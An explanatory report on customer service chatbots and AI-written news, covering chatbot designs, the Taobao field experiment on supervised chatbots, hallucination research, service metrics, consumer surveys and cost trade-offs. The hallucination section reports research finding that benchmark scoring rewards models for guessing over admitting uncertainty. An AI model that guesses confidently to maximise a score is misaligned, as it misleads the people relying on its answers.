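# Customer service chatbots and AI-written news: the evidence on users, accuracy, trust and jobs

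## What are customer service chatbots and AI-written news, and how are their effects measured?

A customer service chatbot is a computer program that answers a company's customers, in writing or by voice, in place of a human service worker. AI-written news is news whose text comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. If only part of the text comes from an LLM, the article counts as AI-assisted. Automated customer service and news writing both predate LLMs. Banks had simple chatbots years before ChatGPT, and in 2014 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began publishing thousands of company earnings reports written by software. LLMs allow software to write about more subjects, but also to make more kinds of errors.

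### Service chatbots, from menus to refunds

A customer might pay 653 for an order, get a refund of 598, and write to ask where the other 55 went. What happens next depends a good deal on the kind of chatbot the shop runs.

The oldest kind of chatbot follows fixed rules. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2023, describes the two usual designs. One is a decision tree, where each menu choice opens the next menu, and the other is a list of keywords, each tied to a reply written in advance. Phone menus work in much the same way. A customer whose refund was too small might click on "refunds" and then "refund status", learn that the refund is complete, and find no option for reporting the wrong amount. A chatbot like this can't make anything up, but it is no help with problems its designers didn't think of.

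A retrieval chatbot compares the question with the company's help pages and returns the closest match, in this case probably a page on how long refunds take. One person complained to the CFPB that a chatbot "seemed to only pull in the same answers from the FAQ page".

An LLM writes a new reply each time. Companies often add retrieval, in which software looks up the relevant help pages and passes them to the model with the customer's question. The customer gets a well-written answer to the question they asked, but the model has no information about their order, which is in neither the help pages nor its training data.

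The most recent systems therefore give the LLM tools, which are small programs that look up or change a record in the company's database. An autonomous chatbot talks to the customer itself and may carry out actions such as refunds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such systems in a simulated shop, whose rules give a fair idea of those a real shop would need. The chatbot must first identify the customer by an email address or a name and zip code. It must check the order's status, since customers can return only what has arrived. Before acting, it must list what it is about to do and wait for a "yes". The refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. If a request falls outside these rules, the chatbot must pass the customer to a person.

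The shop's software enforces some of these rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the model's instructions, so the software wouldn't stop the model from booking a return before the customer has agreed to it.

Companies can also use an LLM to assist workers rather than answer customers directly. The LLM suggests a diagnosis or a reply, and the worker decides what to send.

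### How one refund chat reached a person

The missing 55 comes from an example chat in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao's software sorts incoming chats, sends some standard ones to an autonomous chatbot, and assigns a worker to supervise each of those chats.

The chatbot uses order data and earlier chats to guess the problem. In this case it guessed wrong, and first asked whether the customer wanted to know why a transaction had closed. The customer said no and explained about the 653 and the 598. The chatbot apologized, and the customer sent a screenshot of the refund bill. The chatbot then followed Alibaba's standard procedure and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue with it.

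Two monitoring programs run alongside every such chat. One looks for signs of frustration in the customer's wording, and the other checks whether the request has drifted beyond what the chatbot can handle. If either raises an alarm, the supervising worker takes over. This handover is called an escalation, and the worker can also start one without an alarm. In the example, the chatbot's last answer matched the record, which showed that a refund had gone through, but it didn't help the customer. The worker stepped in at the fourth round of messages, asked for the order number and found that the customer's refund claim had left out a service fee. The worker refunded the fee, and the customer confirmed that the money had arrived.

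### News from templates and news from LLMs

AP's reporters used to write about 300 earnings stories each quarter. In AP's 2014 announcement, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford put the new automated system's capacity at up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long. According to an account relayed by Roush (2015) in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*, analysts at Zacks Investment Research went through company filings, share prices and press releases to build a feed of the numbers AP had requested. Software from Automated Insights then assembled each story using rules that AP's editors had helped set. For example, a rule might select one sentence if profit per share beat the forecast and another if it fell short, then fill in both numbers.

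Articles made this way are called template-based news. AP at first had editors check every story before publication and planned to move to spot checks later. Poynter (2015) reported that each story ended with a note that it "was generated automatically". A publisher's note telling readers about automation is called a disclosure.

A reporter can give an LLM a press release or the transcript of a council meeting and ask for a 400-word article. The draft reads like finished copy on any subject, and nobody has a list of the sentences it might contain. The newsroom then decides whether to check it properly. On a fully automated site, which has no newsroom, software gathers press releases or other outlets' articles, an LLM rewrites them, and the site posts the result.

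### Why LLMs hallucinate and templates mostly don't

A hallucination is a fluent statement by an AI system that is false or has no support in its source. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict, ignore or add to the text that the user supplied. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question about who holds an office today, paired with a passage that names the previous holder. Copying the name from the passage is faithful but out of date, while giving the current holder's name is correct but not supported by the passage. A chatbot that explains a returns policy and a news draft based on a press release both need faithfulness above all, although a faithful draft will repeat any false claims in the release.

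The best-known account of the cause is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI. A version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The account has two parts.

Pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, fits the model to a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns in that text, so LLMs rarely misspell, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

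Their mathematical argument ties writing to judging. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and the task of sorting one from the other. Any model that gives valid statements a high probability and errors a low one could do the sorting. So a model that sorts badly must also write badly, and the bound is roughly

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

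This leads to an estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. A freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text, even if the text contains no mistakes. If 20 percent of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

This doesn't prove that LLMs must hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never does, and later training could in principle teach a model to say so when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened more because most of the tests developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model for high scores also tunes it to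 guess. They apply the analysis to models with search and retrieval too. A help page can supply a fact the model never learned, but the model may still fail to use the page or mix in something from its training.

Software that fills in templates has much less room for this. The problem of fluent but unfaithful text from data is older than LLMs. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) had neural networks write up basketball games from tables of statistics. The networks wrote fluently but were significantly worse than templates at choosing what to report. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), six language-technology experts checked texts that three systems had written from the same 100 sets of data. They found major hallucinations, meaning facts with no support in the data, in 5 percent of the texts from an LLM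 (Llama 3.3) and in none from the rule-based system. Both systems left out facts in 6 percent of texts. The test was small and in-house, and newer LLMs may well do better. LLMs also wrote the rules for the rule-based system, but they did so once, in ordinary code that a programmer can read and correct, and the system then ran without an LLM.

Templates produce errors when a rule or an input number is wrong. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) reports several hallucinations from a rule-based system, which people had to fix in the code. An AP editor told White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors", and that after the fixes, the remaining errors came almost entirely from wrong numbers fed into the system. This is AP's account of its own product, but it fits how the technology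 works.

### What the measures count

Deflection means that a customer's contact ends without reaching a service worker, whether or not the problem is solved. If the Taobao customer had given up when the chatbot replied that there was no issue, the chat would have counted as deflected, and it would have been short and cheap for Alibaba.

A chatbot conversation can be counted as resolved even if the customer's problem was not solved. Intercom charges $0.99 for each chat or email resolution by its chatbot, Fin. It counts a resolution if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Its help page confirms that this includes customers who leave because they are frustrated. A phone call also counts if it cuts off for any reason after one answer from Fin. Intercom reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a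 customer who gives up and emails the head office is still counted as resolved.

Repeat contact is less likely to make the service look better than it is. Alibaba records whether a customer comes back about the same issue within seven days, which some papers call "retrial". This measure still misses customers who give up for good. Chat duration, the time from first message to last, measures speed, but a short chat may mean that the problem was solved or that the customer gave up. Customer ratings, which run from one to five on Taobao, measure how customers felt about the service, but customers rated only 17 percent of the chats that Wang and colleagues studied, and those who did may not be typical.

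Yao and colleagues test chatbots that act on customers' accounts by comparing the shop's database after the chat with what it should contain. They also measure how often a chatbot gets the same request right several times in a row. A chatbot that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts will succeed eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time.

Measuring AI-written news requires different tools, such as AI detectors, which estimate from the text alone whether an AI wrote an article. A detector's verdict on one article is called a flag. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) uses the detector Pangram, which labels each article human-written, mixed or AI-generated. The most important measure of a detector's accuracy is its false positive rate, the share of human-written articles it flags by mistake. Pangram reports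 a rate of about 0.001 percent for news, while outside researchers found 0.08 percent. In a set of 186,500 human-written articles, those rates would produce about 2 and 150 false flags, respectively. The outside figure is safer to use because two of the people who built Pangram also co-wrote the audit. A flag doesn't show who used the AI or why, or what the AI contributed to an article labeled "mixed".

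Perceived credibility is how believable, accurate or fair readers judge an article to be, usually on a rating scale. Readers can rate a false article highly or a true one poorly, so measuring an article's accuracy requires checking its facts.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The best evidence about cause comes from field experiments, which assign a treatment at random in a real workplace or market. Alibaba's managers randomly chose which workers were assigned the chatbot, and the two groups were similar beforehand in age, experience and ratings, so any later difference between them is due to either the chatbot or chance. However, the result comes from one company and one version of the software, so it may not hold elsewhere. Random assignment also makes only the assigned groups comparable. For example, chats that escalate are harder than average, so a researcher who wants to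 study only those has to find similar chats to compare them with, and the comparison is only as good as the match.

In an audit, researchers sample what chatbots or publishers produce and check each item against a standard. This can establish how common something is, within the limits of the sample and the checking tool, but not how it affects customers or readers. Similarly, employment data can show that a company or an occupation has fewer workers than before, but not whether the cause is AI, a weak economy or work moving abroad.

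Surveys record what people report about themselves, so they are well suited to measuring trust but not behavior. Answers also depend on how respondents understand the terms. In Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's survey of companies, the share using AI in customer service fell from about 95 percent to 54 percent in a year. The firm attributes the drop mainly to a narrower idea of what counts as AI.

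A documented case, such as a court ruling or a complaint to a regulator like the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), proves that a problem can happen and often shows exactly how. Such cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because satisfied customers don't file complaints.

Claims by vendors and employers rank last, unless they come with data that others can check. A vendor that charges for each resolved case benefits from defining "resolved" loosely, and an employer may want to tell investors that it saved money or tell the public that nobody lost a job. Some of the numbers are also careless. Roland Berger, which advises companies on this kind of change, puts the average staff cut from AI in financial services at 9.0 percent in its text and at 29 percent in a table two pages later.

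## Do customers get worse service when a chatbot replaces a person?

The best experiment so far is the Taobao one, the source of the refund chat described above. Compared with customers who got a person, those who got a chatbot had shorter chats and came back with the same problem about as often, but they gave clearly lower ratings. Two other trials found that chatbots and human staff did about equally well on questions before a purchase, although one of those trials comes from a vendor. Chatbots also do well in several other studies, but these compare them with a phone menu or no service at all, so they can't show whether customers are worse off when a chatbot replaces a person.

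### The Taobao results

Alibaba ran the experiment from August 15 to 31, 2024, with 647 service workers. The chatbot handled standard requests for 302 of them, who supervised it and answered all other chats themselves. The other 345 answered every chat themselves. Taobao's software labeled chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the chatbot, so Wang and colleagues could compare the chatbot's chats with similar ones that people answered. They also used data from the first two weeks of August, before Alibaba introduced the chatbot, to measure how much each group changed. The data cover 680,676 chats in total.

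| Effect of the chatbot | Suitable chats (5.8%) | All other chats (94.2%) | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | 15% shorter | 2% shorter | 3% shorter |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (could be chance) |

The drop of 0.41 is sizable given that the average rating across all chats was 3.57. It is about the same as one customer in ten switching from a five to a one. The human service wasn't outstanding either, since 43 percent of all chats led to a repeat contact.

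The finding on repeat contacts is less certain than the one on ratings. In the main analysis, which averaged each worker's chats by day, the rate of repeat contacts on suitable chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues averaged by hour instead, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The chatbot may well have left slightly more problems unsolved.

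Overall ratings barely moved because the chatbot handled only 5.8 percent of chats. A loss of 0.41 on those chats lowers the average by about 0.02, and a gain of 0.09 on the rest raises it by slightly more than 0.08. If both effects stayed the same, the chatbot would lower the average once it handled more than about 18 percent of chats. But the effects would probably change, because a chatbot with a larger share would get harder requests, while workers would have more time for the remaining chats.

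Wang and colleagues also attribute the better ratings on chats that did not involve the chatbot to that extra time. Workers in the chatbot group had as many chats open at once as the others, but they switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else. The average is 213 seconds, so this change is small and may not fully explain the better ratings.

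### Where the chatbot lost rating points

The chatbot finished only 35 percent of its chats alone, and the rest were escalated to a worker. An escalation counts as technical if the alarm about the request triggered it, and as emotional if the alarm about the customer's frustration did. Chats in which a worker stepped in without an alarm form a separate group.

Wang and colleagues matched each of the chatbot's chats with one from the group without a chatbot. Both chats in a pair involved the same kind of problem, first messages of similar mood and urgency, and workers with similar records.

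| How the chat went | Share of the chatbot's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alarm | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

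(The paper gives the first duration effect as 64.6 percent. That is a coefficient on the logarithm of duration, and it works out at 48 percent. The other durations here are converted in the same way.)

The paper concentrates on the emotional escalations, which had the worst results but were few. Multiplying each rating loss by its share of chats suggests that emotional escalations account for less than a fifth of the total loss, and the chats that the chatbot finished alone for about two thirds. Nothing had visibly gone wrong in the chats that the chatbot finished alone, which took half the usual time and led to no more repeat contacts than chats with a person.

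Wang and colleagues think that customers disliked how the chatbot communicated. This is plausible, because the workers and the chatbot followed the same standard procedures, so their answers should have been similar in substance. But the experiment didn't test this explanation. Some customers may instead have given up with their problem unsolved, which would lower the ratings without adding repeat contacts.

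The comparison in this second table is also weaker evidence than the main experiment. Matching makes the chats similar at the start, but the categories depend on what happened later. Every emotional escalation involves a customer who became frustrated or doubtful, while many customers in the matching human chats presumably stayed calm, so some of the 0.93 gap would probably exist even if the chatbot had done no harm. The bias runs the other way for the chats that the chatbot finished alone. Those chats went smoothly enough to avoid an escalation, while some of the matching human chats ran into trouble, so the true loss there may be larger than 0.86.

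### Why late handovers fail

In a technical escalation, a worker took over a request that the chatbot couldn't handle. The customer lost time but ended up about as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start.

Emotional escalations came much later in the chat than technical ones. The paper's figures on rounds of messages imply that these customers had gone through six or seven rounds with the chatbot before a person took over, compared with about three for technical escalations. Because frustration triggers emotional escalations, they tend to come after the harm is done. Wang and colleagues tracked negative sentiment through the chats and found that a good deal of it had built up by this stage.

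They also found that workers put less effort into these rescues. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took less initiative, though they showed as much empathy. An LLM scored the content of the messages, and human raters who checked samples of 500 chats mostly agreed with its scores. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu attributes the pattern to learned helplessness, in which people give up because effort seems pointless. She says workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer, and concludes that the "rescue may not be effective at all".

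The evidence for late timing is stronger than the evidence for low effort. One message fewer in ten is a small difference, and an angry customer who ends the chat early gives the worker less chance to ask questions or propose solutions. Pay could also have affected effort. Workers earned a quality bonus on chats unsuitable for the chatbot, but the paper describes only volume-based pay for suitable ones. That might reduce effort whenever a worker takes over from the chatbot, but it can't explain why workers did less after emotional escalations than after technical ones.

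The chats in which workers stepped in without an alarm suggest that earlier help is better. Ratings still fell, but by about half as much as in emotional escalations, and repeat contacts may have declined. However, workers chose which chats to step into, and may have chosen the ones they could save. A firmer test would be to set the alarm to go off earlier in a random half of chats.

Companies could also have specialists do the supervision, and they might notice trouble sooner. Wang and colleagues point out that this would lose the benefit to other chats, which came from having the same people do both jobs. The specialists would also spend their days with upset customers, and Lu thinks they would need extra training, incentives and recognition, according to Tuck School of Business.

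### How far the results apply

Alibaba tested a supervised chatbot on requests it had already selected as standard. Payment questions made up 73 percent of the chats the chatbot finished alone, and after-sales problems only 3 percent, although after-sales problems make up nearly half of all Taobao chats. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a chatbot would handle the most common kind of request, and none of how one would perform without human supervision.

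Customers rated only 17 percent of chats. The share was similar in both groups, which makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves few ratings for the smaller categories. The estimate for emotional escalations uses 446 ratings, from the chatbot's chats and the matching human ones combined. The experiment lasted only 17 days, so workers and customers had little time to get used to the system.

Alibaba developed the chatbot in May 2024, and LLMs have improved a lot since then. A current model would probably misread fewer requests and need a person to step in less often. It is harder to say whether customers would rate it as highly as a person. If the low ratings came from unsolved problems, better models should raise them, but if customers prefer to deal with a person, better models may not help much. Lu's judgment that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely" is based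 on this chatbot and may already be out of date.

A newer study, registered as *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, should help with the question of difficulty. Hired students play customers with scripted inquiries, and either a chatbot or a human worker answers them. The researchers vary the mix of tasks across three experiments, which they planned to run from March 28 to October 31, 2026.

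### Questions before a purchase

The results for chatbots are better when the customer hasn't bought anything yet. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a large shopping platform that sells in more than 100 countries. The platform kept its limited service staff for problems after a sale, so customers who asked about one of its own products before buying got an automatic message that no service was available. In September and October 2023, the platform instead gave a random two thirds of 44,614 such customers an LLM chatbot that answered at any hour and in any language.

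Sales per customer rose by 16.3 percent, from about $1.69 to $1.96. Nearly all of the gain came from more customers buying (about 7.3 percent instead of 6.0 percent). Those who bought didn't spend detectably more. A chatbot could raise sales by misleading people, so Fang and colleagues also checked returns and reviews. Customers returned no more of their orders over the following year, and there was weak evidence that they gave more good reviews. The researchers had no access to the chats, so they couldn't check whether the answers were true.

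This chatbot replaced an apology, and almost any help might have beaten that. Fang and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons with human staff:

| Service | Compared with | Sales per customer | Share of customers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No service | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Chatbot | Human staff | +3.7% (could be chance) | −1.0% (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, then a person if needed | No service | +25.0% | +29.0% |
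| Chatbot, then a person if needed | Human staff | +11.5% (weak evidence) | +4.8% (could be chance) |

The comparison in the second row is the closest to replacing staff with a chatbot. It shows no clear difference in sales between the two, but the margin of error is too wide to show that they are equal. The chatbot's true effect could be anything from about 6 percent worse to 14 percent better. One author worked for the platform and two others were consultants to it, though random assignment limits how much that could affect the results.

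The combination of chatbot and person did best in this study, whereas at Taobao the same arrangement produced lower ratings. The two studies measured different things, but the customers' situation probably matters as well. Many Taobao customers already had a problem when they made contact. Someone who asks whether a coat runs small has nothing to be angry about yet and loses only a little time in a handover.

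The one large trial with 2026 models is also about sales. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a chatbot built on an open Chinese model and trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no chatbot. On 20 of the sites, which already had staffed chat, some visitors got human staff instead. Javo introduced itself as an AI.

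Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26 percent of those served by the chatbot Javo and 11.20 percent of those served by staff went on to buy, book or leave their details as a serious prospect. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for the staff. Tannenbaum puts the cost of a conversation at $0.06 for Javo and $3.40 for a person, though Javo's figure covers only running and monitoring the model. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with having no chatbot, without increasing returns or complaints.

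If these results are right, customers lost nothing by getting a chatbot that identified itself as one. But Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial was not publicly registered and had no independent statistical review. The paper's design section allows Javo to fall up to 10 percent short of the staff and still count as no worse, while the results section uses a limit of 7 percent. A limit fixed in advance shouldn't change, although Javo meets both limits because the reported margin of error extends only to 5 percent below the staff.

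Revenue per visitor was 16.9 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, but only 10 percent higher than with no chatbot. These figures imply that adding GPT-5.2 to a site cut revenue per visitor by about 6 percent, even though only 8 percent of visitors wrote to it. That is hard to believe without an explanation, and it is a reason to wait for an independent trial before relying on the comparison with people.

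### Voice bots

The results for voice bots, which talk to people by phone, also depend heavily on what the bot replaced. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, a 2020 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues (a different team from the Taobao study's), examined a large telecommunications company that replaced its push-button phone menu with a speech recognition system. Calls became longer, at least at first, but customers complained less. Complaints fell for both new and experienced users when requests were simple, but customers with complex requests had to learn to use the system first. Customers complained more and asked for a person more often when the system misheard them. The system predates today's LLMs, and the study compared it with a phone menu, which is not a high standard.

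In debt collection, AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay a missed payment. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in a randomized experiment and a second analysis, reported in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* Handing the case to a human caller six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers who had first heard from the AI had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with people, and they were more likely to miss further payments.

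As at Taobao, a person who took over later couldn't fully make up for a poor start with a machine. Debt collection is otherwise different, because the lender wants something from the borrower, who may prefer a caller that is easy to ignore. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports a study across 11 European countries in which people reacting to scripted collection calls felt less judged by an AI voice than by a human one. That is a benefit for someone in debt, although the study measured reactions to a script, not how callers treat people in practice.

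Some of the difference between bots and people may come from customers knowing that they are talking to a bot. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a Chinese freight platform's voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers, who were randomly assigned to hear different versions. The response rate fell by about 11 percent when the bot said it was a bot. A 2019 experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues found a far larger effect. According to Tannenbaum's summary, bots that hid their identity sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent. Javo's results suggest that this penalty has shrunk or disappeared, at least for people who choose to open a chat window on a shopping site, though people may still hang up on a bot that makes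 an unexpected sales call.

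## Why do customers find chatbots frustrating, and can they insist on a person?

Many chatbots fail to solve the customer's problem and then make it hard to reach someone who could, which explains much of the frustration customers report in surveys. Experiments show that people avoid chatbots, or rate them lower, even when the service is as good as a person's.

As of early December 2026, few customers have a firm legal right to speak to a person. Spanish law includes this right, but companies have until December 28 to comply. A right in California starts on January 1, 2027. Across the EU, companies must tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but no general rule requires companies to put them through to a person.

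### What customers tell pollsters

Nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, according to Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). Qualtrics, which sells customer survey software and AI agents that respond to customers, surveyed more than 20,000 people in 14 countries. Customer Experience Dive quotes the answer these consumers gave as AI support "did not provide any benefit at all". That is an extreme answer, so the other four in five weren't necessarily happy. Only 35 percent said that AI support solves their problem, according to CXM's *Qualtrics' UK Consumer Research Highlights Low Trust in AI*.

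The "four times" in Qualtrics' title compares customer service with AI use in general, where the share who saw no benefit must have been about one in twenty. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people choose when to ask an AI for a recipe or a summary. They often contact customer service because something has gone wrong, and they may have no choice about whether a chatbot answers.

Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) reports a harsher result from a poll of just over 10,000 people by the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond. Nearly 90 percent had no enthusiasm for chatbots. Of those who had used one, seven in ten got no answer to their question, and they often found it difficult or even impossible to reach an employee afterwards. The respondents belong to the association's own panel, and people who join one may be quicker to complain than most. Still, the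 two surveys differ much less than their headlines do. The seven in ten who got no answer are close to the 65 percent in the Qualtrics survey who didn't say that AI support solves their problem.

Surveys of what people prefer depend more on who is asking. AnswerConnect, which sells telephone answering by people, hired the polling firm OnePoll to survey 6,000 adults in October 2025 and reported that 83 percent would rather speak to a real person than to AI. A second survey, of 6,000 people in the US, UK and Canada in spring 2026, put the share at 85 percent, according to AnswerConnect's *AI is transforming the customer experience*. Verint, which sells automated customer service, has a lower figure. Ballard, in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*, reports that 61 percent of customers prefer a person, and that 69 percent of these would switch to self-service if it could fully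 resolve their issue. Each company has published a number that suits its business, but even Verint's figure shows that a majority prefer a person.

The rise from 83 to 85 percent is too small to mean much. Chance alone could move either figure by about a point, and online panels have other errors that are harder to estimate.

In AnswerConnect's 2026 survey, 31 percent of people said they would hang up on an AI, up from 29 percent in the figures that TechIntelPro's *AnswerConnect Survey* (2026) summarizes. According to that summary, businesses could lose up to a third of potential new customers at the first contact. But people don't always do what they say they would in a survey. In the Chinese freight experiment, truck drivers responded only about 11 percent less often when the voice bot identified itself. The drivers were in a different country and hadn't made the call, so the experiment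 doesn't directly test the prediction, but it is a reason not to treat 31 percent as a forecast.

The research and advisory firm Gartner, which sells neither chatbots nor answering services, got more mixed results when it surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Half said that service is easier when companies use generative AI, the kind that writes its own replies, but 87 percent called it essential that such companies offer a way to reach a person (Gartner, 2026). A customer can like a fast answer about delivery times and still want a person for a lost parcel. In the same survey, only 27 percent said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

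Customers were also three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool as to the company's own chatbot. Use of the outside tools nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots hasn't measurably changed since 2022, according to Gartner. So a dislike of talking to software can't be the whole explanation. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to reset a router is also using a chatbot, but one that doesn't belong to the company they have a problem with or control whether they can speak to a person.

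### Why people avoid or mark down chatbots

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, found that many people avoid a chatbot even when they know it usually works. In online experiments that rewarded participants according to their choices, participants used the chatbot more when it performed better. But they used it less than they would have if they had picked the option with the shorter average time, counting both the cases where the chatbot worked and those where it failed.

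Kagan and colleagues call the main reason customers avoid chatbots "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to start with a first stage of service that can't solve everything and may pass the customer on to an expert. A junior employee who transfers difficult calls is also a gatekeeper, so this reluctance isn't specific to AI. Algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to rely on software for something a person could do, made gatekeeper aversion stronger. The published version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, also reports that people used the chatbot less when the stakes were higher and when the experiment made the difference between human and machine more realistic. If realism increases the aversion, simple online experiments probably understate it.

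In laboratory and field settings, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues found that people rated identical service lower when it came from a bot than when it came from a human (*Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, 2023). The researchers traced this to customers' belief that the company was automating to cut its own costs at their expense. The gap disappeared when the company passed on some of the savings as a discount, and it reversed when the bot was plainly better than a human employee.

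That could explain why Taobao customers gave low ratings to the chats that the chatbot finished alone, but this is a guess, because nobody asked them what they thought of Alibaba's motives. The belief is not irrational. Isabelle Zdatny of Qualtrics, commenting on her company's survey, says too many companies use AI to cut costs and not to solve problems.

*Blame the Bot* (2022), by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, found that angry customers were less satisfied with a humanlike chatbot, such as one with a name and a face, than with a plain one. They also thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect. The evidence came from a large set of real chats at an international telecommunications company and four experiments. The researchers attribute the effect to humanlike chatbots raising expectations of what they can do,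 and to angry customers reacting more strongly when those expectations aren't met. Knowledge at Wharton, which features the marketing researcher Stefano Puntoni, similarly recommends machine-like chatbots for billing disputes and technical complaints, and humanlike ones for good news such as an approved loan.

The chatbots in these chats were much less capable than today's. If disappointment causes the harm, a chatbot that can do what its manner leads customers to expect should do less harm. Giving a friendly name to a chatbot that can only quote the help pages would still backfire.

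Companies have also had a commercial reason not to tell customers they are talking to a bot. In the 2019 loan experiment by Luo and colleagues, disclosure eliminated most of the bots' sales. Customers who knew became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bots sold well when customers weren't told. So customers objected to what they believed about bots rather than to how this one performed. The penalty was smaller in the results from the freight platform and Javo, but those come from later years and different settings, so the reason is uncertain.

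Of these causes, failure to help is probably the most important because it happens so often. It also makes the other causes worse, since customers have more reason to resent a gatekeeper that usually fails and to suspect that a useless chatbot is there to save money. Castelo and colleagues' reversal and Verint's 69 percent both suggest that many people would accept a chatbot that reliably solved their problem.

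### When a chatbot saves the company money but costs customers time

An invented example shows why a company might keep a chatbot that most of its customers would be better off without. Suppose a chatbot conversation costs the company $0.50 and takes the customer 6 minutes. Talking to a person costs the company $6 and takes the customer 18 minutes, including a 10-minute wait. Everyone must try the chatbot first, and customers whose problem it doesn't solve go on to a person.

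If the chatbot solves a share *p* of cases, the averages per customer are

company's cost = $0.50 + (1 − *p*) × $6

customer's time = 6 + (1 − *p*) × 18 minutes.

Without a chatbot, the company would spend $6 and the customer 18 minutes. So the chatbot saves the company money once *p* is above 0.50/6, or 1 in 12, but it saves the customer time, on average, only once *p* is above 6/18, or 1 in 3.

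| Share the chatbot solves | Company's cost per customer | Customer's average time | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.20 | 23.1 minutes | Nobody |
| 1 in 12 | $6.00 | 22.5 minutes | Company breaks even, customers lose |
| 20% | $5.30 | 20.4 minutes | Company |
| 1 in 3 | $4.50 | 18.0 minutes | Company; customers break even |
| 50% | $3.50 | 15.0 minutes | Both |
| 70% | $2.30 | 11.4 minutes | Both |

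When a chatbot resolves between 1 in 12 and 1 in 3 contacts, the company saves money but its customers lose time. At 20 percent, a company with 100,000 contacts a year saves $70,000, while its customers spend an extra 4,000 hours. The company saves $17.50 for each extra hour its customers spend, but its accounts show only the money saved.

A company saves money once the share of cases its chatbot solves exceeds the chatbot's cost divided by a person's cost. With Tannenbaum's figures for Javo, $0.06 for the chatbot and $3.40 for a person, that is about 1 case in 57. This threshold falls toward zero as chatbots get cheaper. The share a chatbot must solve to save customers time doesn't depend on its price, so the gap between the two widens.

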